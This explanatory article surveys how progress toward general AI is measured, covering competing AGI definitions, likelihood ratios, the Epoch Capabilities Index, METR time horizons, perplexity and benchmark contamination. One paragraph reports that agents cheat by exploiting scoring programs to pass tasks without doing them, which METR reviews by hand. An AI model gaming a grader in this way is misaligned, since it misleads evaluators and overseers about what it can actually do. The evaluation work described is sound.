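# Measuring progress toward general intelligence: benchmarks, unseen tasks and the use of AI at work

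## What general intelligence means and what counts as evidence of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above. General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether doing the tasks or learning to do them is what counts, and much of the argument over how close AI has come to AGI comes from that disagreement. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

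People mostly judge AI's progress by scores on standard tests, success on tasks that a system never met in training, and the spread of AI into everyday work. These measures can disagree. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models tests adapted from those psychologists give to people, on a scale where 100% stands for AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. But in the 2026 edition of a yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey, only 37% of organizations reported that AI had added anything to their operating earnings, essentially the same share as the year before, as ITPro reported in *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains and enterprise impact*. Yet in *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organizations were scaling up AI agents,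 up from 27% a year earlier.

Judging by test results alone, AI went almost a third of the way to AGI in two years, but company accounts show little sign of that progress. Which picture is closer to the truth depends on what general intelligence is and how much we can learn about it from each kind of evidence.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with driving much of the progress in AI, because they are cheap to run and the same for everyone. A model such as GPT-5 gets most of its abilities from its training data, which is the text, code, images and worked problems that the developer uses to adjust the model's internal numbers. If a benchmark's tasks, their answers or close equivalents end up in that data (contamination), a high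 score may only show that the model has seen the material before. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose makers keep the tasks from developers. Burnell and colleagues recommend held-out tests for this reason and complain that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public.

Other tests give the model tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Definitions vary, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI stresses independence from the user, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The same model can score differently in a different harness. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with gains from its harness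 to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people will use, but they want the human comparison group to have the same tools.

Transfer is the use on one task of what a system learned on another. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that a ruler can measure length directly, but "mathematical ability" is an abstraction that someone must first define, and a software engineer may define it differently from a cognitive scientist. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks construct validity into parts that can be checked separately: whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability, whether the score predicts performance in real settings, and whether it rises and falls with scores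 on tests of similar abilities, and only with those.

"General intelligence" is a good deal harder to pin down than mathematical ability.

### Three families of definition

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) says that a hundred AI experts would likely give a hundred related but different definitions of AGI. Most of the influential definitions fall into three families, which differ in what counts as progress.

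One family of definitions is based on performance at work that people value. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind like the focus on results over mechanism and accept that economic value is at least a potential yardstick. But they object that some of what we call intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, and that measuring AGI by economic value seems to require someone to deploy it first. Law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do.

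Morris and colleagues' own scheme, the Levels of AGI, focuses on performance and does not require deployment. It rates a system on two scales, performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (over how wide a range of tasks it does so). Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "Competent", means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Expert" is the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The comparison is only with people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with fluent, literate English speakers. A narrow system can get a high rating. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman at that single task. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks, including learning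 new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", a rating that is now only of historical interest. They placed OpenAI's charter definition at "Virtuoso" and thought "Competent" best matched many of the older definitions. They did not list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must master.

Chollet would reject this measure altogether. Chess illustrates his argument. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is also an ability to learn many other things, so we are right to infer that a strong human player is intelligent. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can program the skill in by hand or supply unlimited training games. Chollet writes that developers can reach any level of skill this way, with enough built-in knowledge or practice, so a system's skill is no evidence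 of how it would cope with a task it had not prepared for. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from the organization that runs the benchmarks descended from his, defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

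One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That seems reasonable. A retired surgeon who has become slow to learn new things still knows a great deal, and most people would count at least some of that knowledge as part of intelligence.

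The remaining family is modelled on the range of human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues say an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results tend to go together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, so a high score in one cannot make up for a zero in another. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new information in long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues also use ten headings, but theirs include social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They treat speed separately, while Hendrycks and colleagues count it among the ten. They also propose comparing the system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and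 reporting a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) expresses surprise that this family arrived so late, given that psychologists have had a definition of general intelligence for decades. Chollet, however, was cautious about this approach because people acquire reading and writing through experience, so he argues that tests of them end up measuring skill. He also argues that a list of human abilities may be too specific to humans to apply to a machine.

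A hypothetical case shows how the families of definitions differ. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million completed tax returns until it beats most accountants at filling them in. Under OpenAI's definition, this is a small step toward AGI because filling in tax returns is paid work. Under Chollet's, it is no step because the skill came from large amounts of training data. Under the human-range definition, it might slightly raise the score in one of ten domains and leave the memory score at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, so GPT-5's score is compatible with the flat earnings figure.

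### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, graded the competing definitions by how well independent judges could use each one to settle whether a system is AGI. He assessed whether each definition yields a clear test, demands breadth, specifies whether the system must act autonomously and whom or what to compare it with, and keeps the same meaning over time. He split the performance family into three, which gives five rows.

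| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks (popular claims) | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Human range (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
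| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

The bottom two rows have identical grades even though the two definitions measure quite different things, so the grades cannot be used to choose between them. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring himself, and he says nobody has independently checked the results yet, so the grades are best read as one careful person's opinion.

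His worked example is more persuasive than the grades. He takes a claim often heard between 2023 and 2025, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against each definition using evidence from those years. Under the popular definition, the claim can be confirmed if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. Under the economic one, it can't be settled without evidence that AI is replacing labor broadly. The systems rate as "Emerging" on the Levels of AGI. The claim fails under the human-range definition because of the missing memory, and under the learning-efficiency definition because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a set of puzzles that people find easy. Newer systems could change any of these results, but a better model will not remove the disagreement, which arose without any dispute about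 what the systems could do. Some would rather stop arguing over definitions, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against AGI as a goal for the field.

### How new is a new task?

Chollet, Hendrycks and Morris all want to see a system cope with something new, but a task can be new to different degrees. For the model trained on ten million tax returns, the return of a household that was not in the data is only a new instance. Arguing that household's case before a tribunal is a new kind of task, although much of what the model learned still applies. Diagnosing a sick horse is a task in an entirely new field.

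These grades roughly follow Chollet's scale of generalization. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when software that learned to tell cats from dogs sorts photographs it has never seen. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, were capable of it.

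Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet thinks that in such cases the developers solve the puzzles themselves, in the abstract, and then write the solution into the program. A held-out test does not guarantee that the tasks are new to developers. If the hidden tasks follow the same pattern as published samples, developers can prepare for that pattern, and only the instances will be new. Combining dozens of tasks into one benchmark also does little to help if developers know the list in advance.

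### How much a sign is worth

A good sign of rising general ability is one that would be surprising if general ability had not risen. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{signal, if general ability rose})}{P(\text{signal, if it did not})}$$

The odds you should hold after seeing a signal are the odds you held before it, multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the signal is worthless as evidence, however impressive it looks.

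The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 50% probability, or odds of 1:1, that general ability rose between one model and the next. The new model then gets a high score on a public test. The chance of such a score is 0.9 if general ability rose and 0.6 if it did not. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5:1 and the probability to 60%. Suppose instead that the model gets a high score on a hidden test made up of new kinds of task, where the chance is 0.6 if general ability rose and 0.1 if it did not. The ratio is 6, so the probability rises from 50% to about 86%. The hidden test is harder to pass in both cases, but passing it is better evidence because a model is so unlikely to do so if general ability did not rise.

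An easy test, such as the public one, is most informative when a system fails it. On the same numbers, a low score on the public test has a chance of 0.1 if ability rose and 0.4 if it did not, which lowers the probability that ability rose to 20%. A low score on the hidden test lowers it only to about 31%.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises the idea that enough separate public tests should average out the flaws of each. This works if the flaws are independent. Two independent tests with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 2.25, which raises the probability from 60% with one test to 69% with both. But if the same leaked training data produced both high scores, the second score adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 60%.

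The same calculation applies to flat earnings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions. That takes time, so flat earnings are likely whether or not general ability rose. If the chance of flat earnings is 0.7 when ability rose and 0.9 when it didn't (again, invented figures), seeing them lowers the probability that ability rose only from 50% to about 44%.

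With test scores, few people dispute the first number in each pair, because a more generally able system would probably do well on a decent test. The disagreement is about the second number, the chance of a high score even if the system is not more generally able. Chollet's objection to skill gained through preparation implies that this number is large for any test developers can prepare for. If it is 0.9 rather than 0.6 for the public test, the ratio is 1 and the probability that the system is more generally able stays at 50%. If it is 0.2, the probability rises to 82%. The hidden test is open to the same challenge. If developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles for practice, its second number may be 0.4 rather than 0.1, which would make it no stronger as evidence than the public test was at 0.6.

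Part of this dispute is about what went into the training data and how closely the practice tasks resembled the test, which better information could settle. The rest comes from different definitions of general intelligence. If a developer got the high score by paying experts in two hundred occupations to write training examples, Chollet would say the score did not show a rise in general ability, and would raise the second number accordingly. Someone who accepts the definition in OpenAI's charter would say that a system able to outperform people in two hundred occupations has moved toward AGI, whatever it cost to train.

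## How benchmark scores are turned into measures of overall ability

Averaging scores from different benchmarks doesn't give a reliable measure of overall ability, because some benchmarks are much harder than others. If a model from 2021 scored 90% on a test of common sense and a model from 2026 scored 40% on a set of research problems in mathematics, averaging each model's available scores would rank the older model higher. Comparing them only on tests that both took is fairer, but there may be no such tests, or the shared ones may be much too easy or too hard to show a difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable.

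Even on a single test, gains of the same size can remove different shares of the errors. Going from 45% to 50% removes one error in eleven, while going from 94% to 99% removes five in six. The choice of tests also affects what an average measures. An average over nine coding tests and one law test mostly measures coding.

Anyone who combines benchmark scores into a single number has to choose a unit. The research organization Epoch AI uses the difficulty of the tests, and the evaluation group METR uses hours of human work. Hendrycks and colleagues use a list of human abilities, and OpenAI has recently proposed using how well a model predicts text.

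### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch borrowed its method from item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that each model has one ability and each benchmark has one difficulty, and that the gap between them determines the score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a short range of ability.

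An invented example shows how this puts old and new models on one scale. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, 0. The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, so its ability is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, which must be 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, so its ability is 1 unit above that, at 4. Although the old and new models never took the same test, we can say that they are 4 units apart and predict that the old model would score about 5% on the hard test.

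Real data are less tidy, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues used a computer to adjust all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer of the benchmarks because those models were no use for linking the tests together. According to Epoch AI, the public index now uses 41 benchmarks.

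The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more able than a score of 130. A given difference corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of success on a given benchmark.

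On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top position for about a year and that no model since has held it for much more than three months. The top score has recently risen by roughly 15 points a year. From April 2024 it grew 90% faster than before, a change that Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about seven points, or about half a year of progress, so the index often can't show which of two models with close scores is better.

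A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues' formula accounts for about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. Two models with the same ECI can therefore be good at different things. A good fit doesn't establish that a single general ability produces the scores.

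The benchmark scores behind the index also have weaknesses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Epoch AI takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. This favors models that people have tested in more ways. Some scores come from outside groups that used different harnesses. Contamination or faulty tasks that distort a benchmark's scores also distort the index. Most of the tasks have answers that are easy to check, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

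Anthropic keeps a private version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has too few links to the public data to compare its values with Epoch's. After examining Anthropic's research for eleven weeks, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving on this private index at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR added that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before the speedup might have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot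 verify much of this.

### METR's time horizon

A newcomer can't tell from an ECI of 167 what a model can do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, wanted a unit that people already understand, and chose the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. There are 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each, but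 Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time. For those, METR uses a time supplied by an expert.

Each agent then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve for the chance $p$ of success on a task that takes people time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

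The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and $\beta$ describes how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. METR uses the logarithm of the length because doubling a task from one minute to two is more like doubling it from one hour to two than like adding a minute to an hour-long task.

A hypothetical agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below the 60-minute horizon, or about 12 minutes. So an agent with a "one-hour horizon" meets even the fairly weak standard of 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

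The gap can be wider in practice. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These horizons correspond to a slope of about 0.4.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely between them. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How hard a task is for an AI model evidently depends on a good deal besides how long it takes a human.

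#### Doubling times and the newest models

METR's estimates of time horizons have risen from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, or less than fourfold growth a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, or about sevenfold growth a year.

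The most recent values are the least reliable, because METR has too few long tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein responded to the excitement over that result by stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

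The choice of statistical method also matters more for recent models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes the correction of a mistake that had inflated time horizon estimates. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on those for older models.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The public chart then did not change for months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file on October 6, dates the last logged update to May 8.

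Agents can also cheat by exploiting the scoring program to pass a task without doing it. METR's staff therefore review suspicious attempts and sometimes change the result. They can count a cheating attempt as a failure, a success or neither, and this choice affects the time horizon. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider any of them robust.

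#### Whether an hour is always an hour

METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. They found that the assumption holds fairly well except for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder than shorter ones. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Much of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls in this range, so it may have been less impressive than it looked.

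Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, their rescaled results were almost identical to METR's. The chart seems to be a good measure of ability on METR's software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian also caution that the relationship could bend again for tasks longer than those METR has now.

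A bigger worry for measuring general intelligence is whether the tasks are representative. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and almost all of them involve computing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the human sample so small and biased, that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since something has clearly improved a lot, but METR itself makes several of the same points. It says that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, though from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

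People also use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon, and thinks the resulting estimates are far too long for real work. Using figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own research, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

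Some of this gap is expected because the people METR timed were new to each project, and someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four most likely arises because ordinary research tasks are vaguer than METR's. The close match between the ECI and the time horizon doesn't help here, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can check.

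### Scores based on human abilities

A model that can't form lasting memories loses little on METR's scale or the ECI. METR's tasks need no memory of earlier work, and the ECI's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Such a model loses points directly on the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, where memory storage is one of ten equally weighted domains.

The ten domains need not have equal weight. It isn't clear that speed should count for as much as reasoning, for example. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so all of its 57 points came from the other nine domains. If we leave memory storage out, the score rises to 63%. If we give it 30% of the total, on the grounds that an employee who learned nothing from one day to the next would be close to useless, the score falls to 44%. If we multiply the domain scores instead of adding them, GPT-5's overall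 score is zero, because a zero in any domain makes the product zero.

Someone who thinks a harness can make up for poor memory by keeping notes will prefer the higher figure. The test results are identical in all these cases, so the disagreement is about how much memory matters to general intelligence. The direction of change is more certain than its size. A model that improves in some domains and gets worse in none can't lose points under any set of weights, but the weights determine how many points it gains. The 57% figure is also old, since it is for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

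Burnell and colleagues' profile of strengths and weaknesses avoids the problem of choosing weights, and its comparison with ordinary adults accounts for differences in test difficulty. Suppose a system scores 70% on a memory test and 60% on a reasoning test, while the typical adult scores 80% and 40%. The system is below average at memory and above average at reasoning, even though its raw score is higher on the memory test.

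This is probably the most informative way to report results under the human-range definition, but it requires recruiting a suitable group of people for every test. We also can't always rank two models from their profiles. If one is better at reasoning and the other at social cognition, we need weights again to say which is closer to AGI.

### Perplexity

The measures so far all depend on a choice of tasks. In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one that doesn't involve tasks in the ordinary sense. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that AI developers should track how well their base models predict text. A base model is the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent.

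To measure perplexity, the developer runs the model on text that it kept out of training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

If a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three successive tokens, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. The token given a probability of 0.1 contributes most of the total. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this average, and lower values are better. Here it is about 2.8, which is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over 2.8 tokens each time.

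Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. Pachocki reports that when OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics, and he expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1. GPT-3.5 already predicted the easy tokens well, so this seemingly small improvement comes from tokens that take more understanding to predict.

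Perplexity is appealing because it doesn't saturate the way an exam does. The same test can give meaningful scores for both GPT-2 and a model from 2026, which isn't true of most benchmarks. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which human abilities matter.

However, a developer could make large gains while its models' perplexity stayed flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On METR's estimates, the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours between those two models. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from post-training and from reasoning at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, even though it greatly increases what a model can do.

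Conversely, a developer that trained on more code resembling OpenAI's would get a lower perplexity on this test without making its model more able in other respects. Similarly, Pachocki says in a footnote that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The test also uses little text. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

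Log-perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total of 100 on the logarithmic scale, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested dividing the total by the text's length in bytes, which would remove this difference. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to the same test text. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

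Perplexity is best thought of as a measure of one ingredient of ability. The evidence linking it to general intelligence is that models with lower perplexity have turned out to be able to do more. thezvi notes that it is hard to tell how much of this is cause and effect, because everything about the models has been improving at once. Pachocki himself says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity values.

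### Saturation

Perplexity also has a limit, because no model could predict human-written code perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that floor, even if each small gain then brings a larger increase in ability. Models reach the limit of ordinary benchmarks much sooner. Epoch AI notes that within one to three years, top scores are typically too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems.

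The ECI formula shows why this happens. On a benchmark of 43 problems with a slope of 1, two models with abilities 1 unit below and 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 27% and 73%, a difference of about 20 problems. Two models 3 and 5 units above it are just as far apart in ability, but they should score 95% and 99%, a difference of less than two problems. One ambiguous question or lucky guess could hide most of that gap. Adding harder benchmarks lets an index keep distinguishing between stronger models, but the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark is uncertain at first because few models do well on it. Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason.

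FrontierMath Tier 4, the most difficult part of Epoch's mathematics collection, was among those hard benchmarks. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version with 43 problems, which Epoch released in June 2026. In September 2026, 14 months after the original launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the only problem that no AI model had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

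Epoch changed the test between the two results, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5% of the full set would have solved less than 9% of the sound ones.

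## Why a benchmark score can rise without general ability rising

A small model can beat a much better one on a test if it has memorized the answers. *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 200 public science questions until it had memorized them, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The tiny model scored 100% on those questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini 81%. The new questions seem to have been slightly harder, since GPT-4o-mini's score also fell by 3.5 points, but memorization must explain most of the tiny model's 26-point drop.

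Few developers would do anything so crude on purpose, but copies and reworded versions of tests get into training data by accident. Developers also write practice tasks that resemble a test, and some tests contain faulty tasks that reward the wrong thing. All of these raise the second number in the likelihood ratio, the chance of a high score when general ability has not risen.

### Exact contamination

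Developers collect training text from websites, code repositories and research papers, where public tests also circulate. They usually look for copied test items by matching strings of text. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the training text, and for GPT-4 it searched for shared strings of 50 characters. Such searches take little enough computation to run on enormous amounts of text, but changing every thirteenth word of a question would hide it from the 13-word search. Searching for shorter runs would catch more copies, but it would also flag unrelated text, since thousands of problems contain phrases such as "what is the total number of".

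Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for copied test questions in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Base models normally continue with more questions in the same format. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the real test's next questions, in order and with correct answers, and once reproduced a spelling mistake. Counting only complete matches of question and answer, the paper recovered 96% of HumanEval (short programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) from ERNIE. The same method recovered 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and less than 1% of GSM8K from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

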